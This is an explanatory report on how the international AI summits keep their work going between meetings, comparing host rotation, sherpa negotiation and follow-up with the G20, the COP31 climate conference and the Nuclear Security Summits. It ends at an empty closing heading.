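# How the international AI summits are kept on track between meetings

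## The AI summits and the work that falls between them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss how to handle artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Geneva is next, in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) will host in 2028.

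Each summit lasts a few days and ends with promises. What happens to those promises over the following months depends on the officials who draft texts, the expert groups, and the offices that keep the files, all of which get much less attention. They and their meetings and procedures make up the intersessional machinery, which works on a summit's business until the next summit begins.

### What the summits have produced

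The host is the government that organises a summit and, in most informal forums, sets its agenda. At the G20, a group of large economies, and at the UN climate conferences, this role is called the presidency.

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by companies |
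| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | To come |
| 2028 summit | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | To come |

The first three dates come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the yearbook of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Geneva dates come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. At the New Delhi summit, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and the UAE the one after, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

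Governments mostly make their promises in declarations. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They resolved to keep cooperating on those risks, including at future summits. They called such models "frontier AI", meaning chiefly general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Some writers prefer "advanced AI".

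The New Delhi Declaration has far more endorsers but commits them to less. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described it as nonbinding. The full text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times and no deadlines. Its endorsers mostly "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, and a playbook on training workers.

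Companies also make commitments at the AI summits, and all summit commitments are voluntary. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, count the Seoul commitments among the main achievements of the early summits. Leading developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including Chinese firms, promised to put safety frameworks in place and present them in Paris a little under nine months later. Companies made further pledges in New Delhi (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

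The summits also lead to commissioned reports. After Bletchley, ministers told the UK Parliament about a "State of the Science" report on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It grew into the International AI Safety Report. The law firm Wiggin (2026) dates the first full edition to January 2025, and the second came out in 2026. A promise to produce a report is the easiest kind to check, because the report either appears or it doesn't. A promise to cooperate is among the hardest, since almost any later meeting could count as keeping it.

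Long-running conferences usually start with governments signing a convention, which creates an office to convene the meetings. The yearly UN climate conferences began this way. The AI summits started without a treaty or charter and still have none, so each host has to set up most of the organisation afresh. For the 2027 Geneva summit, Switzerland's cabinet chose the theme, put its ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications in the lead, and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. It estimated the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The UAE does not have to keep any of these arrangements in 2028.

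### How a promise lapses

Even sincere promises can fade between summits, partly because officials change jobs. Henry de Zoete advised the British prime minister on AI, led the preparations for Bletchley and was one of the lead negotiators for Seoul. He left that post in July 2024, the month Britain changed government, two months after the Seoul summit and seven months before the companies' frameworks were due. He later co-wrote the 2025 paper by Velasco and colleagues, so his knowledge of the negotiations was not lost, but he was no longer in the government that had conducted them.

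New hosts also bring new priorities. The agenda widened from the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley to five workstreams in Paris and seven "chakras", or pillars, in New Delhi. When a topic shrinks from a whole summit to part of one workstream, the older promises made under it lose most of their audience. The New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the three earlier summits nor the Seoul commitments. Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised that Geneva would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*), though this is only a statement of intent for now.

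Nobody keeps a full record of what the summits have produced, either. Before the Paris summit, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that declarations and commitments on different topics would pile up from one meeting to the next and become hard to track. Since then, even counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers have differed. Fortune reported 88 countries and international organisations. The list posted by the Indian embassy in Belgrade has 89 entries, made up of 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum reported 89 countries plus the EU. New India Samachar, an Indian government magazine, later put the figure at 91 in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Late endorsements probably explain some of the difference. Still, the names of the endorsers are about the simplest thing to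 record about a declaration, and it would be much harder to keep track of what each endorser has done since.

The last cause is that the technology keeps changing. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a promise about it doesn't cover a fixed set of systems. A safety test that suited the models of May 2024 may miss important risks in those of 2026, and a company could keep its promise to the letter without addressing new dangers. Longer gaps between meetings make this worse. The gap was about six and a half months between Bletchley and Seoul, eight and a half between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi, and it will be sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva.

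### Six jobs for the months in between

These weaknesses and the ordinary work of preparing a large meeting create six jobs: keeping the record, negotiating the next text, doing the technical work, checking delivery, handing over to the next host, and reacting to events.

An established organisation has a secretariat, a standing office that keeps the papers, prepares meetings and follows up decisions. Where there is none, the host's civil servants do what they can. The British government, for example, still keeps the Bletchley Declaration on its website and has updated the page to record that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. But the page covers only one summit's document, and its upkeep depends on one government choosing to continue.

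Sherpas negotiate the next text. A sherpa is the personal representative of a head of state or government who prepares a summit and bargains over its wording; the name comes from the Himalayan people famous for guiding climbers. Leaders draft very little. A working paper of the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states meet, contains a revised draft of the New Delhi Declaration with the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. The draft's two closing paragraphs match the final version word for word. Collecting the names took until the end. Fortune reported that many people expected the declaration on the Friday of the summit week, but it came out late on Saturday, with both the United States and China endorsing it.

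Sherpas are generalists, so the technical work usually goes to working groups of officials or experts, each drafting proposals on one subject. In the months before the Paris summit, France ran working groups that were open to companies, academics and civil society. Velasco suggested joint groups that carry over from summit to summit, with room to add, merge or close some of them. Otherwise, when a group dissolves with its summit, the people who take up its unfinished work have to start again. Some technical work already continues regardless of who hosts. Bengio's panel writes its reports, and the government-run AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023 study and test advanced models.

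Checking delivery means comparing the promises with what governments and companies then did. Any shortfall is called the implementation gap. A secretariat can do the checking if its members allow it, but they often prefer not to be assessed. At the G20, which has no secretariat, outside university researchers do the scoring. Neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi text assigns the task to anyone.

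Summit series usually manage the handover between hosts through a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together to pass on knowledge. The AI summits have no formal troika, but their hosts cooperate in some of the same ways. Switzerland prepared its offer to host in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit a year before hosting its own, as Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reported.

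Reacting to events is the least settled of the six. Informal forums tend to leave it to the host, who can call the sherpas or ministers to an extra meeting, while scientific and testing bodies supply the facts. The Swiss have kept their two priorities for Geneva broad so that the programme can cover new developments. This would help with a surprise in the spring of 2027 but very little with one in July, because the next scheduled summit would then be in 2028.

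### Two proposals from Oxford

The most developed plans for doing these jobs better come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The first, a January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues, has thirty authors from Google DeepMind and from universities and policy institutes in several countries, including China. They drew on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. They argued that the series had to become more formal and less improvised, with the governance of advanced AI kept at the centre. They made six recommendations, covering how often to meet, who should host, who should take part, who should set the agenda, what kind of secretariat to have, and how to work with the UN and the network of safety institutes. Not every author backed every recommendation.

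Eighteen months and two summits later, part of the same group published an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 15 July 2026). They credited the series with wider participation, a declaration in New Delhi and hosts in place through 2028. The UN had meanwhile established its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the group found that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which they concluded limits its long-term effect on policy. They were also concerned that the growing public side of the summits would displace sustained work on frontier AI. They largely repeated their earlier recommendations, including a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings alongside the summits.

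The finding about informality is hard to dispute, given how Geneva is taking shape, but the claim about policy effect is less certain. No formal version of the AI series exists for comparison, so the case for more structure has to rest on the experience of other forums. The 2025 memo called the first two summits successes largely because of what they produced, and at least one of its authors had helped run them.

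In the memo, Velasco and colleagues were also cautious about how far to go. They thought the loose arrangements had helped win governments over, since each host could shape a summit around its own interests and so had good reason to have its leader back the event. A standing office or a shared agenda takes away some of that freedom. Governments would have to agree to the loss in advance, and Velasco and colleagues expected that to be harder than choosing the right design.

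## Rotating hosts and the handover from one government to the next

The government that hosts an AI summit picks the theme, draws up the guest list, writes the first draft of the declaration, sets the budget and appoints the people who run the event. When the summit closes, those powers pass to another government, which may use them differently.

A host government can settle a lot alone, including who attends. Velasco and colleagues write that the British government invited 28 participants to a day of ministerial talks at Bletchley and only some of them to the leaders' session the next day. The full group endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The smaller group, which did not include China, agreed a further statement on safety testing. Britain and South Korea repeated the format in Seoul, so British officials' 2023 decision about who attended each session shaped two summits. When France hosted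 next, it invited about 90 countries.

The host also has a less visible advantage because it controls the draft. Its officials choose which proposals the other governments see on paper, and a delegation that wants something else has to argue for a change.

Much of what a host builds up does not pass to the next host. Before the Paris summit, the French worked hard to secure China's attendance. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a January 2025 analysis by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the effort. Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration in May 2024 confirming that China would take part. Anne Bouverot and others from the French summit team met officials and academics in Beijing that November. Chinese ministries need longer notice than most, and the French had learned to give it. The next host had to rely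 on its own contacts or ask the French to share theirs.

Velasco and colleagues list irregular records and lost knowledge among the drawbacks of leaving everything to the host. They also note that the first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts may have less.

### From "safety" to "trust"

Each host has also redefined the subject. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused mainly on safety. South Korea, whose summit drew only about 30 governments, added innovation and inclusivity as priorities. France's AI Action Summit had five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became part of the trust track. The French also added two days of science, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events around the two official days. India chose "impact" as its theme and ran seven working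 groups. Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The endorsements have changed as much as the themes.

| Summit | Theme | Governments endorsing the main text | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Action | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
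| New Delhi, 2026 | Impact | 88 to 91 countries and organisations, depending on the count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva, 2027 | Bridging Innovation and Trust | To come | | | |

The figure for Seoul is low partly because of who took part. The Seoul Declaration came out of the leaders' session, which China did not join. Ministers issued a broader statement the next day, backed by 27 countries and the EU but again not by China.

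The sharpest break came in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the statement, the third declaration in a series that the United Kingdom had founded fifteen months earlier. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. A redraft that satisfied the British government might well have annoyed the Americans further. Dennis and colleagues had made senior engagement by both the United States and China one of their three tests of success for Paris. China signed the statement, and the United States attended the summit without signing.

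Both governments returned to the list of endorsers in New Delhi, but that declaration required so little of them that it was easy to sign. The longer list is therefore not proof that governments had come to agree on more.

Dennis and colleagues thought the wider agenda could bring emerging AI powers such as India into the series, but they also saw a risk that it would dilute the work on safety. India went on to host the next summit. A host benefits from broader participation immediately, through attendance and publicity, while any loss of attention to older promises affects later hosts.

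### How Switzerland is preparing for Geneva

Switzerland has had more notice than most previous hosts. In June 2025, two years before the summit will open, it first announced plans to host. Its cabinet, the Federal Council, confirmed the plan in January 2026, and the following month President Parmelin secured Geneva as the venue in a meeting with Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi.

The Swiss Federal Council did not approve the detailed organisation until 12 August 2026, nearly six months after the New Delhi summit and ten months before the Geneva summit. The two priorities under the Geneva theme are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The first is an economic aim that any government could support, and the second brings safety back into the official wording.

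The same decision gave overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, the first person to serve two full terms as CERN's director-general. Her job as Delegate is to help set the summit's direction, bring in senior figures from Switzerland and abroad, and push for initiatives that could come out of it. The foreign and economic affairs departments work with the lead ministry on preparations.

The Swiss Federal Council said in January that the existing federal budget and contributions from third parties would pay for the summit. In August it added that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The rule matters because some likely sponsors also make the technology under discussion.

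Cooperation with India and the UAE exists, but little of it is written down. The August decision assigns tasks only to Swiss departments and to Gianotti. It calls for the summit to produce partnerships and joint approaches with a lasting impact, but does not name an office to look after them afterwards.

### Ways to choose a host

The AI series has no rule for choosing hosts. The organisers at Bletchley lined up the next two, Seoul and Paris, which gave France more than a year to prepare. But about three weeks before the Paris summit, nobody had announced the host after France, and Dennis and colleagues, writing at the time, could only guess that it would be India because India was co-chair. The series now has its next two hosts lined up again, Geneva and the UAE.

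Velasco and colleagues compare four more orderly methods. Fixed rotation, which the G7 group of rich democracies uses, lets everyone know the order years in advance, but a turn can fall to a government that is poorly prepared or has little interest in the subject. In bidding, candidates present their plans and the members vote, which tests commitment but favours richer countries. Regional turns spread the role around the world but make the summits more uneven. Joint hosting splits the cost and can pair a richer country with a poorer one, but the partners may deadlock.

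Under one proposal, hosting would rotate among regions, and countries in the region whose turn it is would bid. A core group of leading AI countries would vote on the bids two years ahead, and only members of that group could host. Venues would also be neutral, to keep the major AI powers taking part.

These conditions conflict for the next summit, in 2027. The memo's provisional core group has sixteen members, including the UAE but not Switzerland. Switzerland therefore could not have bid for 2027 under the rules as first sketched, though it has perhaps the best claim to neutrality of any country in the series. Velasco and colleagues intended the criteria to be open to review, so this can be fixed. Dennis and colleagues addressed the same difficulty by proposing that a leading AI state and another country run each summit together.

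In practice the series has relied on partial joint hosting. Britain helped South Korea run the Seoul summit, so organisers of the first meeting were still on hand for the second. India co-chaired Paris before hosting its own summit, and the UAE will do the same in Geneva. A future host that co-chairs sees the negotiations from the inside, which is more useful than receiving documents afterwards, and learns which governments objected to what.

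### Troikas and trios

A troika makes this sort of help routine. The Council of the EU goes further by having three successive chair countries agree a joint programme. The chair passes to a new country every six months, so the programme covers eighteen months, and each country keeps its own priorities within it. Velasco and colleagues suggest a version for the AI summits, in which three hosts would share a roadmap.

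It is hard to tell how much continuity the EU's trios produce, because files can outlast a change of presidency for other reasons. The Council has a large permanent secretariat, and many of its files are draft laws from the European Commission, which remain under negotiation whoever is in the chair. EU governments also stopped rotating the chair of their leaders' meetings in 2009 and gave it to a full-time president, which suggests that they did not expect three-country teams to be enough at the highest level.

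Copying the EU model would also create a timing problem. Three EU presidencies last 18 months, while the three AI summits from Paris to Geneva span 28 months. A 28-month programme would be out of date well before its end unless the hosts kept rewriting it, so Velasco and colleagues want regular reviews of any roadmap.

The G20 has used a troika for years, but its 2026 presidency has shown how easily a new chair can exclude the previous one. The United States took over from South Africa on 1 December 2025. Two weeks later it held its first sherpa meeting in Washington without inviting South Africa, the Indian news agency ANI reported, citing a State Department release. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already said that South Africa would not be invited because of policy differences. He accused it of ignoring American input and blocking negotiations during its year as chair. The United States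 had stayed away from South Africa's summit.

The new chair did not want the knowledge that a troika is meant to pass on. The Americans also replaced more than a dozen inherited working groups, on subjects ranging from health to agriculture, with four of their own. Three deal with cutting regulation, affordable energy and new technologies including AI, and the fourth looks for common ground on trade. Officials who had spent years on other subjects lost their place in the process, at least until another presidency restores it.

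The other nineteen members did not stop any of this, and all of them sent representatives to the Washington meeting. Poland came as the only full guest. Leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Because the host controls the invitations, it can remove a member of the troika by not inviting it, and other governments would have to risk their own seats to object.

Most G20 handovers have been less bitter than this one, but the G20@20 Review, a study of the forum's first two decades, still found that continuity was generally weak. A troika seems to work best between governments that would probably have helped each other anyway. India, Switzerland and the UAE fit that description well enough for now, but a troika would not protect the summits from a future host that rejects what came before.

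### One climate summit, two governments in charge

Türkiye and Australia tried a more radical way to divide the work at COP31, the UN climate conference of November 2026. Türkiye hosted and held the presidency, while Australia ran the negotiations.

UN climate rules already separate the roles of host and president, according to Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026). The host supplies the venue and logistics, while the president leads the talks, upholds the rules of procedure and seeks consensus. One country normally does both, and the UN's five regional groups take turns to provide it. In 2026 the turn belonged to a group of Western European countries and others such as Australia, Canada, Türkiye and the United States, and the group had to decide unanimously.

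By one count, 23 of the group's 28 members backed Australia, but Türkiye would not withdraw. Hosts are usually known two years ahead, but this one was still undecided after the conference of November 2024 and the mid-year talks of 2025. If the deadlock had lasted, the conference would have gone by default to Bonn, where the climate convention has its headquarters. Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister, said this would have meant twelve months with "No COP President in place, no plan", according to the Australian news site RenewEconomy. Regional rotation had settled which group should provide the host, but the group had to agree unanimously, so a single determined candidate could hold up everyone else.

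The two governments reached their compromise at the November 2025 conference in Brazil. The text, in the Australian Government's *COP to be hosted by Türkiye with Australia leading negotiations* (2025), splits the work as follows:

| Türkiye, as host and COP31 President | Australia, as President of Negotiations |
|---|---|
| Venue, logistics and the leaders' summit | Consultations with governments through the year |
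| Formal presidency under UN rules | "Exclusive authority" over the negotiations, including draft texts |
| The action agenda of voluntary initiatives | Choice of the ministers and others who steer the talks |
| Communications about the conference | Preparatory meeting in the Pacific |

Bowen told reporters that he would have "all the powers of COP presidency" to handle the negotiations, according to the Australian outlet Capital Brief. Legally his position was weaker, because the Turkish president of the conference delegated the role to him. If the two governments disagreed, they were to consult until they resolved the matter "to mutual satisfaction", and the agreement named no one to break a tie. In March 2026, Global Observatory asked whether Türkiye would have the final word and warned that neither country might feel enough ownership to push for a strong result.

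The preparations went broadly to plan. At an early meeting with UN officials, Türkiye's climate minister, Murat Kurum, promised leadership that would be "clear about responsibilities and based on consultation", in the words of a notice from the Australian climate department (DCCEEW), *Australia, Türkiye and UN hold first official meeting to progress COP31*. *What the Pre-COP in the Pacific Tells Us About What to Expect* (Kurmelovs, 2026) reported in October that the Pacific meeting took place over four days in Fiji. The meeting gave small island states that could never have hosted a full climate conference a formal part in preparing one.

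The conference ended badly. The joint presidency wanted governments to adopt an "Antalya pact" as the cover decision, a political statement that covers the negotiations as a whole. According to *History*, an account by the advocacy group Power Shift Africa, an 18-page draft on 16 November called for faster action to phase out fossil fuels, but a new version three days later did not explicitly mention them. Two University of Melbourne researchers wrote in an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026) that Australia and Türkiye offered support for electrification instead, which seemed to satisfy Saudi Arabia but not the EU or several vulnerable countries. At least 32 countries rejected the final text, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). The talks closed on 22 November, two days late, after the longest climate conference on record.

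The failure was partial, as governments still reached agreement on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls the results on support for workers in the shift to clean energy and for countries hit by climate disasters fairly limited or procedural.

The divided leadership may have contributed to the pact's collapse. According to Power Shift Africa, veteran observers complained that it struggled to show unified authority and left competing drafts unresolved until the final hours. In the most detailed account, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that by the last Saturday the presidency had not consulted several groups of developing countries for two days. Some negotiators took their objections to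 the Australians, after which a larger bloc met the Turkish side separately. One negotiator suggested that Türkiye should take over the talks. Chatterjee and Kung rely on unnamed sources and write for a network that holds the EU mainly responsible, but divided authority would be expected to lead to separate meetings like these. Accounts differ on who was in the chair when the pact collapsed. Chatterjee and Kung report that Kurum presided over the end of the plenary, whereas Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), posted within the hour, identifies the chair as a vice-president from Azerbaijan.

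Still, the dispute over substance was enough by itself to prevent a pact. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) describes two rival explanations given in the closing session. The EU, Panama and some island states blamed the omission of fossil fuels, while African countries and much of the developing world blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised. Neither complaint was about who chaired the talks. *COP31*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that the final week "descended into disarray" but attributes the lack of a pact to geopolitics and the need for consensus. Earlier climate conferences in The Hague in 2000 and Copenhagen in 2009 also ended without an overarching result, even though each had one government in charge.

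Brazil's conference the year before counts somewhat against the joint presidency. Saudi Arabia and Russia also blocked any reference to fossil fuels there, but Brazil promised to develop a roadmap for the transition itself, outside the formal talks, and governments adopted a cover decision without it. Brazil could make that offer on its own authority. In Antalya, Australia led the drafting while Türkiye held the presidency, so a similar offer would have needed both. It is impossible to know whether either wanted to make one. The split probably made the last days slower and more confused, and it may have removed a way out of the deadlock, but the evidence does not show that a single president would have saved the pact.

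The division also made it less clear who was responsible afterwards. Menon and Jackson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair*, that calls for Bowen to resign began in Australia on the Monday after the talks. Australia's authority over the negotiations ended with the conference, while Türkiye's presidency runs until the next one opens. Australia therefore has no formal duty to repair the text, even though it knows most about why the text failed.

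The convention's draft rules include a safeguard that does not depend on either of them. An item that governments fail to finish goes automatically onto the agenda of the next session. Chatterjee and Kung report that this happened to three items in Antalya, including a work programme on cutting emissions. The AI summits have no equivalent rule, so a subject that negotiators leave unfinished in Geneva will come back in 2028 only if the UAE wants it to.

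### The case for letting hosts lead

Much is lost at each handover, but the argument for leaving power with hosts is that summits depend on a leader who wants them to succeed. A president or prime minister with a personal stake will call counterparts, press companies for commitments and order reluctant ministries to cooperate. Velasco and colleagues add that a host's negotiators can use the visibility of the event to win concessions. Few governments want to spoil another leader's summit. Macron's agreement with Xi, nine months before the Paris meeting, is the kind of effort a leader makes for a summit his own country is hosting.

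Governments that lead a conference can also keep promoting an idea after formal talks stall on it. Brazil launched its fossil fuel roadmap in Antalya, a year after its own conference, and won backing from producers including India, Germany and Nigeria. Australia and Türkiye kept promoting the electrification target they had failed to put into the pact, and around 80 countries signed it. Both initiatives are voluntary, like everything the AI summits produce.

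But a leader can be eager to host a meeting without being enthusiastic about its subject. Türkiye's President Erdoğan fought hard for the climate conference and then used his opening speech to announce two large new oilfields. Velasco and colleagues also concede that determined leaders in Britain and France, rather than the loose format, may have won governments over to the early AI summits. If so, the same format would be much less effective for a host whose leader had other priorities.

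One proposed compromise is to divide the agenda. A committee of leading AI countries would decide what the summits do about advanced AI. The host would run a second track on public benefits as it saw fit and have the final say over its own summit's results. Hosts could still promote their own ideas, but work on the most capable systems would no longer depend on each new government's interests.

Switzerland will be an unusual test of the strong-host argument because its Federal Council governs collectively and the presidency passes to a different member every year. Parmelin, who announced the Geneva summit beside Modi, will no longer be president when it opens in June 2027. Gianotti, who does not lead a government, will have to do much of the persuading that a single leader did for earlier summits.

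## Sherpa tracks: negotiating on a leader's behalf between summits

In most summit series, sherpas do the persuading that Gianotti will have to do for Switzerland. Each leader names one, and the sherpas meet several times before a summit to agree on what their leaders will announce there. The sherpa track consists of these meetings and the work of the officials who report to the sherpas.

Sherpas often hold another senior post. Zane Dangor, who chaired the G20 sherpas during South Africa's presidency in 2025, was also director-general of the country's foreign ministry, according to T20 South Africa, part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20. Deputies, or sous-sherpas, do much of the line-by-line work. The organisers of the first Nuclear Security Summit, in 2010, required every country to appoint a sherpa, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.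 Gary Samore, the American sherpa, said that the sherpas met three times, with several more meetings of the sous-sherpas "who get into the real details".

### How a draft reaches the leaders

Each year, a new G20 presidency starts on 1 December and calls its first sherpa meeting soon afterwards, as the United States did in 2025. Over the following months, officials from health, trade, digital and other ministries draft proposals in working groups, many of which end their year with a meeting of ministers. The sherpas supervise the groups, decide which results deserve the leaders' attention and combine them into one declaration. At their third meeting under South Africa's presidency, in late June 2025, they reviewed the groups' progress and discussed the issues for the November summit. Finance ministries and central banks run a separate track, with finance deputies in place of sherpas.

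Most of the bargaining over the declaration comes late. John Kirton of the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group compared two versions of the South African text in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (2025). The second draft, from after 16 October, had 7,770 words and 136 commitments. The declaration of 22 November had 10,940 words and 195 commitments, so negotiators had added 59 commitments in about five weeks. The South African presidency released the text at the start of the first session, before the leaders' discussion began.

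The G20 decides by consensus, so a single sherpa can hold up a sentence. Negotiators commonly put disputed words in square brackets, and the sous-sherpas first try to remove the brackets one by one. If they fail, the sherpas may look for vaguer wording, trade one passage for another, or drop the sentence. A few disputes go up to the leaders. According to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), members credited informal talks between leaders with breaking old deadlocks, and sherpas wanted future hosts to leave more time for these "sofa talks".

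None of these methods works on a government that stays away. When the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit, the other members issued their declaration without it.

### What a ministry cannot promise

An official from a digital ministry can agree to a sentence on testing AI models, but if carrying it out needs money from the treasury or help from an intelligence agency, either can refuse. A sherpa can take the question to the president or prime minister, who can overrule both. Other sherpas therefore have more reason to believe that their colleague's promise will be kept.

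Laura Holgate, a former American sherpa, wrote in an essay for Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) that removing dangerous nuclear material could mean shutting down facilities or moving away from established technologies, sometimes at high cost. She thought this took political will at the highest levels. The institutes and ministries that ran research reactors probably had little reason to make such changes voluntarily.

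Although a sherpa speaks for the leader, the finance ministry may be negotiating something different in its own track. More than a third of G20 members told the South African G20 Presidency that coordination between the sherpa and finance tracks was inadequate. In a separate review by the finance track, 75% of respondents wanted it to improve.

The workload has also grown. In 2012 the G20's sherpa track had about six working groups, as Ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa's G20 team recalled in Channel Africa's *G20 leaders receive report on forum's achievements, future focus*. By 2025 it had 15, too many for any leader to give much time to each. A sherpa for an AI summit deals with one broad subject, which should make it easier to get the leader's attention, at least in the weeks before the meeting.

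### Pledges that did not need consensus

President Obama called for the Nuclear Security Summits in 2009 to keep terrorists from obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb. The summits took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, with 47 to 53 countries taking part each time. The promises countries made were voluntary, as they are at the AI summits.

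Part of the sherpas' work was to produce a communiqué that everyone could accept. They refined it for months, as governments repeatedly disagreed about how nuclear security related to disarmament, whether the texts should cover material in military programmes, and how much information countries should share. Holgate wrote that the finished communiqués contained several caveats and constraints.

The summits achieved more through promises that needed no common text. Organisers encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that the country would take or had recently completed. In 2010 Ukraine promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium, which was enough for four bombs according to the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), and it finished in 2012. Russia seized Crimea about two years later. Cann, Davenport and Parker point out in *The Nuclear Security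 Summit* (2016) that the conflict would have increased the risk of theft if the uranium had still been there.

From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, or "gift baskets". Any participant could propose one, and countries had time at the sherpas' planning meetings to present their ideas and recruit partners. Some baskets attracted only three countries and others as many as 35. Countries offered 13 in Seoul and 14 in The Hague, where more than half were updates of earlier ones. The Belfer Center's *Progress at the Hague Nuclear Security Summit* describes the Seoul baskets as cautious and the Hague baskets as going further.

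The most ambitious basket, from 2014, built on the security recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear watchdog. Countries are free to ignore those recommendations, but 35 promised to meet their intent in national rules and to accept reviews by foreign experts. A consensus text with that content would have been much harder to get, since 18 participants did not sign. That October the sponsors had the IAEA circulate the promise as an official document, which let countries outside the summits join. China and India signed up in 2016.

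The drawback is that a country can stay out. Before the last summit, Azerbaijan, China, Gabon, India and Saudi Arabia had not joined any basket, and China and India have nuclear weapons. The Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort against epidemics, still adopted the method under the name "action packages", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts*.

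### Reporting back, and counting the results

Leaders expected to have to account for their promises at the next summit. At an early planning meeting for Seoul, governments rejected a common template for progress reports, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. Yet more than 90% of participants submitted a report in 2012 and again in 2014. The reports varied in quality, but many of the later ones were longer and more precise. Cann and colleagues think the approaching meetings pushed countries to finish what they had promised, because no leader wanted to look weak on security in front of the others.

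The figures for the 2010 pledges fit that explanation. Two American non-governmental groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, found that countries had completed roughly 60% of the pledges after one year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By the Seoul summit a year later, countries had completed more than 90% of the 60 pledges counted by Cann and colleagues for the same two groups. Some of the increase would have come with time anyway.

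The totals for the whole series depend on who was counting. The White House counted more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and nearly 90 more at the fourth. Countries had carried out over three-quarters of those from the first three by March 2016. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 over all four summits, an average of 18 per country. They probably counted smaller items. Their entry for Algeria, for example, includes a regional workshop on nuclear forensics and a master's degree course in nuclear security.

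All these figures deserve some caution. The American government was grading a process that its own president had started. The non-governmental groups used other sources too, but they worked mainly from the countries' progress reports and sent draft profiles to the embassies for checking. A house gift could also be something a country had already done, which makes a high completion rate easier to reach.

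The removal of nuclear material is stronger evidence, because the quantities are physical and another country often receives them. Cann and colleagues put the total at more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium by early 2016. The summits deserve only part of the credit, because many of these removals were old goals that the summits sped up.

### After the last summit

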